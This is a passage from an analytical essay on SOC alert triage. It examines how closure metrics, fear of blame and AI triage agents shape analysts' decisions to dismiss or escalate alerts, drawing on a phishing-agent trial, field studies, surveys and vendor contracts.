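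The same article puts the danger point at about 70% of capacity, beyond which the time spent on each alert rises and decision quality drops sharply. The equation supports the concern about delay but can't predict decision quality, so that part of the claim rests on the writer's experience.

These are reasons to collect the numbers, but planning a shift requires only the team's totals. The manager could add analysts when the queue grows without ranking anyone by tickets closed.

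### Whether response time is a good measure

Chismon recommends response time as one of the few measures worth reporting. Palo Alto Networks' *Do Your SOC Metrics Incentivize Bad Behavior?* (2020) argues that a similar measure, mean time to resolution, suits teams whose goal is network uptime but can be harmful in a SOC.

The disagreement is largely about which tickets go into the average. If it covers every ticket, harmless alerts dominate it and analysts can bring it down by dismissing them faster. Chismon means the time taken to detect and respond to attacks, and closing an attack's alert does not count as responding to it.

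Even so, an average based on real attacks can mislead. Suppose five attacks trigger alerts in a month. The SOC contains four of them in 30 minutes each, and the fifth takes ten hours, for a mean of 2.4 hours. If an analyst had wrongly closed the fifth alert and nobody had found out, the SOC would have recorded only four attacks, with a mean of 30 minutes, and would have looked almost five times as fast.

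Exercises avoid this problem because the people running them know which attacks they launched. A red team plays the attacker without warning the defenders. In a purple team exercise, attackers and defenders work together, which is less realistic but leaves time to test more routes into the network. Chismon recommends both, partly because real attacks should rarely get far enough inside an organization to provide much data.

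In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of red team exercises at two unnamed organizations. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* that the red team got into both networks by sending deceptive emails. At the water organization, the SOC investigated the alerts and quarantined the three affected computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the government organization, the red team read the SOC staff's email and saw them receive low- and medium-severity alerts about the intrusion and do nothing. The red team then reached sensitive business systems undetected.

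CISA partly blamed thousands of false positives, some rated more severe than the alerts that mattered. Starks does not mention what targets either SOC had, so the comparison doesn't show whether closure metrics contributed. The exercise did reveal a problem that ticket statistics could have missed, since they would have looked normal if the government SOC's analysts had closed the important alerts as harmless.

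The water organization's three times are also a very small sample. After it blocked the first intrusion, insiders gave the red team access to a computer so the exercise could continue. The red team then reached sensitive systems and cloud resources before the defenders detected it again. A SOC can respond to one kind of attack within minutes and to another much more slowly.

CISA's SILENTSHIELD assessments are longer exercises in which the agency imitates a foreign state's hackers without notice and measures how long they could stay on the network. The result reflects the performance of the whole SOC, so a manager would learn little from it about which analysts dismiss too many alerts.

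### Pairing speed with accuracy

A common compromise is to pair each measure with another that would get worse if analysts gamed the first. *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, argues that a single metric is useless until a manager compares it with a related one. CyberCX's *Measurements that matter*, drawing on a SOC with about 30 analysts, reports that timing the first look at an alert rewards minimal investigation, while measuring accuracy alone makes the work too slow.

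Rapid7 proposes combining closure figures with the rates of true and false positives, to find out how many real detections the SOC gets for what it spends. This may help a manager find detectors that waste analysts' time, but it is a weak check on dismissal, because the rates usually come from the analysts' own verdicts. In the eight-hour shift above, the analyst who dismissed the attack would have reported 24 false positives out of 24, and a manager might well have decided the detector needed adjusting.

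The same problem arises when software does the triage. Boles (2026) warns in *How security leaders should measure AI SOC performance* that a low escalation rate can hide false dismissals. Boles works for Intezer, a security vendor, but the point holds whether a person or a program closes the alert.

In *A systematic method for measuring the performance of a cyber security operations centre analyst*, Agyepong, Cherdantseva and colleagues (2023) argue that existing metrics overlook important parts of the job, and they propose a broader assessment. A broader score would help analysts like B, whose strengths don't appear in closure figures. But it would discourage wrong closures only if someone other than the analyst checked the verdicts, either by planting simulated attacks in the queue or by re-examining a sample of closed alerts.

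## How fear of a missed attack leads to needless escalation

Closure targets push analysts to dismiss alerts, but the fear of missing an attack pushes them to escalate. An analyst who thinks an alert is almost certainly harmless may still pass it on so that nobody can later accuse them of ignoring it. This is defensive escalation, in which an analyst escalates mainly to avoid blame rather than because the evidence calls for it.

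### Interviews at managed providers

The most direct evidence comes from Alahmadi and colleagues, who found that analysts who monitor networks for clients are under pressure to raise every suspicious alarm, because they want to avoid fines and looking incompetent. An engineer at a British provider told them that most analysts are afraid not to raise alarms with the customer, and that they raise quite a lot "to be on the safe side".

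The researchers mainly studied alarm quality. They surveyed 20 practitioners about their tools, then held interviews of about an hour each and sorted the transcripts by theme. Very few new themes came up after the 13th interview, so interviewing more people like them would probably have added little.

The evidence for defensive escalation itself is thin. Nobody counted how many alarms analysts had raised out of fear, and the paper's account of the pressure comes from four interviewees. Only one of them had the job title of analyst; two were engineers, and the fourth was the security chief of an in-house SOC. The only remark the paper quotes about fines concerns those that start when a service becomes unavailable to the customer, not fines for missing an attack.

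It was also a convenience sample. The researchers approached senior people through existing institutional contacts, who then arranged interviews with their staff. Four of the five providers were in the UK and one was in Bulgaria. Analysts whose bosses arranged their interviews may have been guarded about their fears, or readier to blame clients than their employer. The interviews are decent evidence that the motive exists, but they can't show how common it is.

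### What changes when the ticket moves

Much escalation is part of the job. *Ask Me Anything* (2017), a paper on a conversational tool for security workers, notes that tier 1 analysts typically have little or no authority to act on a suspected attack, so they escalate the alert.

Moving it also moves the responsibility, since whoever closes the ticket answers for it. The analyst, meanwhile, has a dated warning on record.

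Practitioners regard a clear handover as good work. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* draws on interviews with 15 of them at eight organizations, who wanted reports to state what the analyst had examined, what conclusion the evidence supported, and where responsibility passed to another team. One said that clear roles let them escalate without hesitation and avoid over-analyzing matters outside their responsibility. This division of labor is sensible, but it would also suit an analyst who escalates a difficult case only to avoid dealing with it.

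The easiest way for an analyst to get protection from blame is to forward the alert without analyzing it. In the same interviews, a data-center analyst with 17 years' experience complained that SOC reports often just list IP addresses, leaving readers to find out where those systems are and what they do. An analyst can also hedge, since a report of "suspicious activity, possibly legitimate, please review" will look right whatever happens. The interviewees did complain of ambiguous conclusions, but they attributed these to missing information about the client's systems rather than to analysts protecting themselves.

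Analysts can also raise an alert's severity. Marking it "critical" protects them from the accusation that they played it down, but someone else may be woken to respond. There is no direct evidence that this happens, though priority ratings can be used to check it in part.

According to *Security Navigator 2026*, the annual report of the large European provider Orange Cyberdefense, analysts gave 97% of incidents one of the two middle priorities in 2020. In the latest data, they did so for 80% of confirmed incidents, and the share given the top priority had doubled. The company believes its analysts have become more willing to commit to a high or low priority. Inflated severity could explain some of the growth in top-priority incidents, but not the growth the company also reports in lowest-priority ones.

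Finally, an analyst can ask a senior colleague to approve the decision. At one in-house SOC, the security chief told Alahmadi and colleagues that an analyst could turn around and ask the manager, who sat three feet away. The manager's answer may well improve the decision, and it also means the analyst didn't make it alone.

### How many escalations prove harmless

Providers rarely publish how often clients reject their escalations. The closest figures come from Orange Cyberdefense, whose analysts handled 139,373 flagged incidents in the 11 months to August 2025. They confirmed 13.67% as real and classed 67.81% as false positives. Another 11.65% turned out to be legitimate activity after the analysts consulted the customer, and the rest had no category.

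The company describes confirmed incidents as ones it had raised with the customer. If no false positives reached customers, about 46% of the incidents raised with them were harmless (11.65 out of 25.32), and the share would be higher if some did. Such rates vary greatly with the service and the definitions. For example, launch slides for Orange Cyberdefense's *Security Navigator 2026* (2026) give a confirmation rate of 51% for its separate service for small and medium businesses.

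The number of these harmless cases doesn't measure how many escalations were defensive, because often only the customer knows whether an activity is legitimate, and asking them is the proper way to find out.

Even so, every harmless case an analyst escalates takes up somebody's time. Suppose ten real attacks reach the analyst's queue in a year, and the client has 500 hours to spend on escalated cases. The invented figures below show how a more cautious analyst can leave the client less safe.

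| | Selective analyst | Frightened analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts escalated | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Real attacks among them | 8 | 10 |
| Client's time per alert | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Chance that the client recognizes a real attack | 90% | 50% |
| Attacks recognized, on average | 7.2 | 5 |

The client has missed five attacks even though the frightened analyst missed none. The client may also stop trusting the analyst. Alahmadi and colleagues cite research linking excessive alarms to mistrust and slower human responses, and people probably react similarly to a colleague who keeps raising false alarms. Those who receive a correct escalation may then fail to act on it, as happened at the retailer Target in 2013, although that case doesn't show that earlier needless escalations were the reason.

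### Defensive decisions in government and medicine

Researchers have measured defensive decisions more thoroughly outside security. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They defined a defensive decision as choosing an option that protects oneself over the one best for the organization. They asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. About 80% of managers reported at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

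Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their team treated errors as something to learn from instead of looking for the person responsible. The correlation was −0.31, so how teams handled errors accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in defensive decisions. The survey can't show which caused the other, and it relied on superiors to forward the invitation to their subordinates. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) followed up with an experiment in which 315 managers responded to scenarios. Defensive decisions increased when speaking up in the team felt unsafe and the leader also seemed inauthentic.

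A patient with chest pain who is probably fine is the closest medical parallel to a doubtful alert. Quinn, Chung and Kim (2023), in *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain*, analyzed about 1.16 million US emergency visits for low-risk chest pain from 2008 to 2017. Doctors admitted 16.6% of these patients to the hospital. Each additional paid malpractice claim per 100,000 residents in a state was associated with a 3.7-percentage-point increase in that rate. Admissions for actual heart attacks, where doctors have little discretion, showed no such association.

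This pattern is what we would expect if fear mainly affects uncertain cases. But the published model compares each state with itself over time without adjusting for the year. Claims and admissions both fell during the decade, while better blood tests and guidelines made it easier to send patients home, so some of the association may be coincidence. The researchers also excluded patients who received a major cardiac diagnosis, stayed three days or longer, or died within 30 days. This removed most admissions that uncovered something serious, so we can't tell from the study whether extra caution saved anyone.

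Frakes and Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), compared the care of patients who could sue with that of patients who could not. Active-duty members of the US military cannot sue over negligent care at military hospitals, but their dependents can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. Closures of base hospitals moved some patients from one system to the other for reasons unrelated to their health. Immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, attributes much of the difference to fewer diagnostic tests.

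Surveys of doctors suggest a much larger effect. In *Defensive medicine practices as a result of malpractice claims*, a 2023 survey of 1,797 physicians in Egypt, 86.8% admitted making unnecessary referrals, the medical equivalent of needless escalations. The countries and measures differ, but the two results are compatible regardless, because nearly every doctor can practice defensively occasionally without adding much to the total. Similarly, a survey in which most analysts admitted to defensive escalation would not prove that such escalations make up much of the queue.

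SOC analysts probably also favor the option that is easier to defend, especially when an alert is doubtful, though the size of the effect may differ. Lawsuits are a major concern for doctors, whereas the German managers mostly described avoiding conflict or giving in to superiors. An analyst worried about an angry client seems closer to the managers.

### Telling prudence from self-protection

Analysts have good reason to escalate doubtful alerts. At the organization's 0.4% threshold in the earlier example, about 249 of every 250 borderline alerts they escalated would prove harmless, but every one would still be worth escalating. A client's complaint that most escalated alerts turn out to be harmless therefore doesn't show that the analyst is being defensive, or even wrong.

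The argument weakens as alert volume grows. A needless escalation takes a few minutes of a client's time in a quiet week, but when the client is already skimming alerts, it draws attention away from those that deserve it more.

One way to distinguish prudent escalation from defensive escalation is to ask whether the analyst would still escalate if no one could trace the decision to them. Suppose an analyst sees a 2% chance that a tunnel from a client's server belongs to an attacker. Escalating is prudent if the analyst would do it anyway because 2% is too much risk for that server, and defensive if they do it only because their name is on the decision.

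Testing whether an analyst would still escalate without their name on the ticket assumes that the analyst cares what happens to the client. A tired or indifferent analyst might close every anonymous ticket, including alerts that deserve escalation. Artinger and colleagues' definition helps because it depends on which option the analyst believed was best for the organization. A defensive escalation can still be the right decision. An analyst who thinks a 2% risk is acceptable but escalates out of fear has done what an organization with a 0.4% escalation threshold would want.

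Quinn and colleagues cite a survey in which physicians who were admitting patients with chest pain said they would not have admitted 29% of them if the legal environment had tolerated some missed cases. The military study comes closer to a real test, although doctors who are immune from lawsuits are still named on the patient's chart.

A supervisor reading a single ticket can only look for hints that the analyst escalated defensively. One item on the checklist in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* is whether a report specifies what the recipient should confirm. "Did your web team set up this tunnel on Tuesday?" gives the client a specific question to answer. A defensive analyst would write "Please investigate" instead, but that may also be all an honest analyst can offer.

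### When dismissal or escalation prevails

Analysts who work for outside clients probably escalate more readily than in-house analysts. Their clients do the follow-up work and can switch providers after a missed attack, and the analysts often lack the information to rule out an attack. In-house analysts can settle many doubts by asking a colleague, and they hear about it quickly when they waste someone's time. However, no study has compared escalation rates in the two settings, and one of the four people who told Alahmadi and colleagues about the pressure to escalate worked in-house.

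Contract terms can also affect escalation. A penalty for missed attacks would encourage it, and a penalty for late notification would encourage analysts to forward alerts before they finish investigating. A penalty for downtime, which the interviewee mentioned, discourages analysts from shutting systems down but not from warning the client. Some providers also keep a playbook of each client's requirements. An analyst who escalates because of a rule in the playbook is following instructions, even if the client set that rule out of fear.

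A quota for closing tickets usually encourages analysts to dismiss alerts. But if a forwarded ticket counts as closed, both the quota and the fear of blame encourage them to escalate alerts quickly, with little analysis.

As in the threshold example, analysts are likely to favor dismissing alerts before a breach and escalating them after it. The change may be temporary, since bail judges' extra caution faded soon after elections. Researchers have yet to publish a before-and-after comparison from a SOC. A provider could use its own tickets to compare how often analysts escalated alerts from the same detection rules before and after a breach. Tickets from unaffected clients would be especially useful, since attackers may still be active in the breached client's network.

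## What analysts do with a machine's verdict, and what changes when software closes alerts itself

Most of the evidence on how people respond to a machine's recommendation has come from courts and tennis. Researchers have recently recorded what security analysts do, first in a randomized trial and then in a working SOC. The analysts in both studies saw every alert they were responsible for. Some products now close alerts they classify as harmless before any analyst sees them, so nobody signs off on the ticket.

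### A trial with planted errors

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft program that examines emails employees have reported as suspicious and marks each one malicious or not malicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the program. In the study, 167 professional analysts from outside the company each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported.

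Bono randomly assigned the participants to three groups. The 52 controls received their emails in random order, with no mention of AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails marked malicious first. The remaining 59 got the same order but didn't know about the agent, which let Bono separate the benefit of sorting the queue from the effect of seeing verdicts.

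The agent had classified all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so there were no errors for analysts to catch. Bono created some by reversing the verdict on a phishing email and attaching an explanation written for a similar harmless one. Each analyst's queue contained one attack marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious. The agent's verdicts on the other four attacks and 19 harmless emails were correct.

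| Email and agent's verdict | What analysts did | Saw the verdict | Controls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, wrongly marked harmless | Missed it | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Harmless, wrongly marked malicious | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.57 |
| Harmless, correctly marked harmless | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Attack, correctly marked malicious | Caught it | 88% | 82% | 0.37 |

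Each analyst saw only one attack marked harmless, so the 46% is about 26 of 56 people, compared with about 9 of 52 controls. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The controls usually recognized the attack from the same emails and attachments, so these contained enough evidence to identify it.

Wrong "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference to the error rate. Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping those verdicts, and they spent about 50% more time on malicious emails than the controls. But each person saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the estimate is imprecise. The six-point increase in the error rate is compatible with anything from a decrease of about 13 points to an increase of 25 (calculated here from the group sizes).

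The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This includes both acting on a system's bad advice and overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag. The report cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI.

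The explanations may also have made the wrong verdicts more convincing. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared several ways of explaining an AI's recommendation in a study of 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants classified 71% of alerts correctly with a short written rationale, and 82% with a confidence bar and a rationale they could open. Novices sometimes accepted the fluent text uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, did not report separately how often people followed wrong recommendations.

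### Following the verdict was a good bet

Analysts in Bono's trial earned four points for catching an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email. They therefore forfeited one point by escalating needlessly and four by wrongly closing an alert. Under the threshold formula, an analyst should call an email malicious when the chance of an attack exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. An email marked "not malicious" therefore had about a 5% chance of being an attack, well below the threshold. Following that verdict earned 0.95 points on average, and overriding it earned 0.20. To justify an override, an analyst needed evidence in the email that was about five times as common in attacks as in harmless messages.

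The next table uses the published percentages to estimate how each group did on an average queue of five attacks and 20 harmless emails. The last row shows an imaginary analyst who followed every verdict without opening an email.

| | Attacks missed | Harmless emails called malicious | Points out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 0.9 | 7.1 | 29 |
| Saw the verdicts | 0.9 | 3.2 | 33 |
| Followed every verdict | 1.0 | 1.0 | 35 |

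Analysts who saw the verdicts would have scored higher by following all of them. Their pay depended on speed as well as points, which made agreeing without checking even more attractive. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 46% was bias, because some of these analysts may have made a reasonable choice to follow a verdict that turned out to be wrong.

The scoring penalizes missed attacks much less than the earlier example does, where a wrong closure cost the organization 250 times as much as a needless escalation. At that ratio, the imaginary analyst would score worse than either group, because one extra missed attack in ten queues would outweigh all the false alarms avoided.

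The two real groups missed about the same number of attacks overall. Those who saw the agent's verdicts missed more of the attacks it marked harmless but caught slightly more of those it marked malicious, although the second difference could easily be due to chance. If the agent had marked more attacks harmless, seeing its verdicts would probably have raised the total number missed.

Participants in the trial had no manager or client to blame them. If they missed an attack, they could lose part of a fee of up to $85, but not their job. The trial therefore shows that analysts can follow a wrong "benign" verdict without fear of punishment. In a SOC, analysts who expect to answer for missed attacks might check more carefully, or they might follow the verdict even more readily if it gives them an excuse. Experiments on accountability in other fields, discussed later, provide some evidence about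 which is more likely.

### What university analysts kept and changed

Banstola and colleagues studied analysts who were signing real tickets. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six analysts used the researchers' AI assistant on 108 tickets, with three of them handling 100 of those. All six had worked in the university's SOC for at least six months. The assistant's draft reports included a verdict and a recommended action.

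Banstola and colleagues compared each draft with the final report. The table shows the verdicts; a few entries are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Assistant's draft verdict | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analyst's final verdict matched the assistant's draft on 72 tickets. Analysts changed the verdict on the other 36 and made it less severe on 34 of them. On seven of those 34, they changed it from "malicious" to "benign". They never changed a draft verdict of "benign".

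That last result could mean that analysts don't look hard at alerts marked harmless, as Bono found, or that all 38 verdicts were correct. The analysts had read the assistant's reasoning before they decided, and no independent expert investigated the tickets again, so the study doesn't show who was right.

Little was at stake in four of the seven conflicts, because the firewall had already blocked the incoming traffic. The assistant treated a match with a malicious signature as decisive, while the analysts gave more weight to the blocked connection and the sender's clean reputation. The assistant made one clear error. Its draft reported a piece of malware as if it were on the computer, when the alert had only linked to information about that malware as background.

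On 34 tickets, analysts also deleted the recommended action and filed a report that recommended doing nothing. They never added an action or replaced one with something stronger. The deletions are not fully independent evidence of dismissal, because an analyst who has decided that an alert is harmless has no reason to keep a recommendation to isolate the computer. On two of the 34, somebody had already taken the necessary action.

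The analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in its first four weeks. Its text accurately described what other security services had reported about an address, but the analysts wanted to see the reports for themselves, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the original pages. In the last four weeks the researchers charted, analysts used the assistant on 48% of the SOC's tickets. They kept at least some of its screenshots on 90% of the tickets they handled after the change, and added their own images to 51 tickets.

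Accountability could explain this caution, but the researchers had also told the analysts about the assistant's limitations, and only experienced staff could use it. Analysts might be less wary of an officially approved product. Their wariness may also fade with use. Near the end of the study, one analyst said they no longer worked tickets without the assistant.

Most of the analysts' checking did not appear in their conversations with the assistant. On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst asked for an investigation and sent no further message. One analyst who did ask a follow-up question discovered that the assistant had invented a suspicious web address. Nothing in the draft distinguished the invented address from a real search result, so a less curious analyst could have signed the draft.

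### When an analyst deletes the doubt

On 26 tickets, the analyst removed the uncertainty expressed in the assistant's draft and closed the ticket as benign. Analysts often had a good reason. Fifteen of the uncertain drafts they closed as benign concerned Cloudflare tunnels like the one described in the first section, which they knew were common among students.

If one of those tunnels had belonged to an attacker, an investigator would have opened the ticket and found a confident verdict, supported by screenshots, with no sign that anyone had doubted it. The investigator might have concluded that the attack was impossible to recognize, even though the software had reported that it couldn't rule one out.

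At this university, the draft survived only in the assistant's logs, which the researchers could read but the SOC's managers could not. With a commercial product, the employer would probably have access to both the logs and the tickets. An investigator could then compare the draft with the ticket and see that the analyst had deleted the assistant's explicit statement of doubt. That could look like concealment, even if the analyst had simply applied local knowledge.

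The analyst would be best protected by replacing the doubt with the reason for setting it aside. A note such as "Tunnels like this are common among our students, and this laptop belongs to one" would let a later reader judge the decision by what the analyst knew. Analysts added substantial text of their own to 26 tickets, but the paper doesn't say whether these were the same tickets.

Fear of blame could explain the deletions, since someone might ask why an analyst closed a ticket that still says "uncertain". Banstola and colleagues suggest more simply that the analysts could reach a decision where the assistant could not. Nobody recorded why they removed each statement. Whatever the motive, a supervisor who wants to re-examine doubtful closures can no longer find them by searching the tickets.

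Rajhans suggests recording which explanations an analyst opened before acting, as evidence of due diligence. The log would help an analyst who had read everything and still made a reasonable mistake. It would also expose an analyst who had approved a verdict without opening the explanation, so analysts might start opening explanations just to get it on record.

### Letting software close what it judges harmless

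In the arrangement Bono calls "resolve-benign", the software closes every alert it judges harmless and analysts see only the rest. Microsoft says the phishing agent it sells works this way, resolving alerts it classifies as false positives and leaving those it considers malicious open for an analyst. Microsoft also says more than 90% of reported emails in most organizations are false positives, so the agent could close most of the queue.

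The same agent can now handle some cloud and identity alerts, including signs that someone is trying common passwords on many accounts. Microsoft still offers those functions as a preview. The security company CrowdStrike sells a system that filters out false positives and closes low-risk alerts within limits the customer sets.

CrowdStrike advertises an accuracy of over 98%, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of missed attacks. Software that closed every network alert at the Illinois supercomputing center would have been 99.99% accurate.

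Bono estimated resolve-benign's performance rather than running it. The analysts in the trial sorted their whole queues, and Bono combined their answers on emails marked malicious with the agent's verdicts on the rest. The calculation covers the agent with its perfect record on the original emails and an agent that catches 80% of attacks, a rate Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements.

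| | Controls, no agent | Resolve-benign, perfect agent | Resolve-benign, agent catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks caught | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| Share of "malicious" calls that were correct | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Attacks caught per minute of analyst time, relative to controls | 1 | 6.5 | 3.1 to 5.0 |

The range in the last row depends on how common attacks are. Most of the gain in speed came from removing harmless emails from the queue, not from showing analysts the verdicts.

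With the 80% agent, the software would close 20 of every 100 attacks before any analyst saw them. Analysts would wrongly reject about 10 of the remaining 80, leaving 70 caught. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimated the loss compared with the controls at four percentage points, which was not statistically significant. He concluded that the productivity gains did not reduce protection.

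That conclusion is too strong. One of the trial's stated questions was whether the share of attacks caught would stay close to the share caught by manual work, for example within three percentage points. The estimated difference is larger than that, and the result is also compatible with a loss of more than ten points.

Bono also argues that having analysts review emails the agent has marked harmless has little benefit, because they usually agree with it. But analysts still caught 54% of the attacks the agent had marked harmless. If they had reviewed everything, they would have caught about 81 of every 100 attacks instead of 70.

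Analysts who saw the verdicts spent an average of 1.8 minutes on a harmless email. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes.) At that speed, reviewing the 20 emails marked harmless would take 36 minutes and catch an average of about half a missed attack, so catching one would take a little over an hour. The analysts would also call about five harmless emails malicious for every missed attack they caught.

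Attacks are rarer outside the trial. In Microsoft's live sample, 11.9% of reported emails were malicious. If 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts are correct and it catches 80% of attacks, about one in 37 of its "harmless" verdicts would be wrong, and finding each missed attack by rechecking those verdicts would take an analyst about two hours. That time is well spent if a missed attack costs $50,000, as in the earlier example, but many phishing emails do no damage. The analyst might also find more attacks by spending the time on something else.

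The planted errors may make review look more useful than it is. Bono made them from emails that the agent had classified correctly, and the controls caught 83% of them. Attacks that really fool the agent could be harder for people to catch too.

Automatic closure looks better where the alternative is that nobody opens the alert. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports on a survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) puts the average at roughly 28% in a survey of 250 people, 60% of whom said that an alert their organization ignored had later proved important. Dropzone AI ran the first survey and Prophet Security published the second, and both sell AI for investigating alerts. The two figures are too far apart to give a reliable average, but using software that misses one attack in five is plainly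 better than leaving the same alerts unread.

### How far SOCs trust unreviewed verdicts

Security teams use AI widely, but few say they let it work entirely alone. The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which surveyed 444 practitioners, found that 79% of SOCs used AI or machine learning tools but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. SANS is a security training organization whose surveys have commercial sponsors.

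In a separate SANS survey on AI, 37% of respondents trusted AI to sort and prioritize alerts without human involvement, and 30% trusted it to confirm a real threat (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). All 536 respondents came from organizations that were using AI or planning to, which may have made them more favorable toward it. A security vendor sponsored the survey, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security.

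About two-thirds of respondents said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. These figures include only errors that somebody noticed. Only 25% measured the share of real threats their AI caught, while 45% measured savings in time and cost. A team that measures only savings could improve its figures by letting software close more alerts.

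Bromiley says in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* that people should verify AI output in proportion to how much an error would harm them. The threshold formula is based on similar reasoning.

In Kohgadai's survey, 57% said that a person must review every verdict before closure, and 40% had senior analysts check a sample. None gave AI full unsupervised autonomy. In the SANS survey, however, 7% of respondents described their AI as fully autonomous, which the questionnaire defined as operating with very little oversight. Respondents may define autonomy differently. For example, a team that lets software close harmless emails might not consider that autonomy.

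Security executives also seem more willing to endorse automation than to deploy it. The *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) by Strike48, which sells AI agents, found that 84% of 100 chief information security officers thought agents should do tier 1 work, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully. The software company Splunk surveyed 650 such executives and found that 6% had fully deployed AI agents in security operations (Salivio, 2026, *CISOs cautious as agentic AI adoption in security lags*).

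None of these surveys checked what the software was doing. The companies behind them also benefit from particular findings, since reports of low trust help sell tools with built-in explanations and reports of neglected alerts help sell automation.

### Who answers for an automatic closure

The person who closes a ticket usually answers for it, but that rule doesn't work when no person has closed it. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) raises the question of whose job it was to catch a critical threat that the model missed. The article draws on a survey of 500 security professionals that Rapid7, a security company, commissioned. Of these, 41% worried about relying on AI too much.

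Vendors' standard contracts push responsibility toward the customer. The *AI Terms and Conditions* of Binary Defense, a managed security provider, make the client solely responsible for decisions based on the AI's output. Binary Defense offers the AI "as is", and the client's only remedy for bad output is to stop using it. The terms also require the client's own staff to review all output, so a client that let the AI's verdicts close alerts automatically would presumably be breaking them. The review requirement is also odd for clients who hired a provider because they had too few staff to review alerts.

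Cyfox, another security vendor, makes customers responsible for judging whether its AI's output is accurate and says they use it at their own risk. Prophet Security's *Master Services Agreement* gives the customer ownership of what the AI produces and disclaims liability for third-party applications, including the outside language models the service uses. Ownership alone doesn't make the customer liable for the output, and Prophet does promise to provide the service as its documentation describes.

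Large customers can negotiate different terms, and a court might not enforce every disclaimer. These contracts also divide losses between companies, leaving the customer to decide which employee to hold responsible.

The obvious person to hold accountable is the manager who decided what the software could close. Microsoft's agent starts work only after someone with administrator rights sets it up and chooses which kinds of alert it will handle. That decision can replace thousands of verdicts by analysts, so the manager should know how many alerts about real attacks the software is likely to close.

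With Microsoft's mix of emails, about one in 37 emails closed by the agent that catches 80% of attacks would be an attack. That is an average risk of 2.7%, compared with the organization's threshold of 0.4% in the earlier example. To bring the average down to 0.4%, the agent would have to catch about 97% of attacks. Even then, some emails would be riskier than the average, and the costs in the example are invented. But a manager who has never estimated any of these numbers would find it hard to defend the policy after a breach.

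The software may not report how many attacks it wrongly closes. Microsoft's documentation lists daily activity, average time to triage and computing capacity used among the measures on the agent's performance page, but it does not mention a count of these errors. The agent could hardly produce one unless somebody checked its work. It records its reasoning for every alert in an audit log, so an investigator could learn why it closed an alert even though no analyst had assessed it.

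The name recorded on an alert the agent closes depends on how the administrator sets up the agent. Microsoft recommends giving the agent its own identity, but an administrator can also connect it to an existing user account. If that account belonged to an employee, their name could presumably appear on closures they had never seen. Microsoft advises using a dedicated account with a recognizable name instead.

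GRC Outlook's *The AI SOC's Hardest Year*, an opinion article, argues that responsibility for an agent's mistake can't end with the vendor. It predicts that organizations will divide responsibility among the chief information security officer, the owner of the software platform and a team that oversees the risks of AI models, as banks do for their credit and trading models. The article recommends settling this division before the first incident. Otherwise, each could reasonably say that another was supposed to be checking.

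Requiring an analyst to approve every closure puts a person's name on each decision again, but the analyst may not check the alerts closely. Analysts in the trial missed nearly half of the attacks marked harmless, even though they had only 25 emails to sort. An employer who asks analysts to approve hundreds of "benign" verdicts in a shift can expect them to miss some attacks, and those analysts would be held accountable for errors the employer could have predicted.

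Under resolve-benign, analysts no longer see the "benign" verdicts, so they can't be blamed for following a wrong one. Every alert that reaches them has a "malicious" verdict, and if they wrongly close one, they have overridden a correct warning. If overriding carries a penalty, as in the earlier model, analysts should escalate more of the alerts they still see, while the software closes most of the others with no analyst recorded as responsible.

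## How observers assign blame when a person overrides or follows a machine

When a wrongly closed alert comes to light, a manager, client or investigator reads the ticket and decides how much the analyst is to blame. Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment on how these readers judge SOC analysts. Experiments on blame for data breaches have asked about companies and account holders instead. The closest evidence comes from studies that asked mock jurors about radiologists who missed something on a scan while using AI. Wrongly calling a scan normal is much like wrongly closing an alert, because in both cases the problem goes unaddressed and gets worse.

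### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

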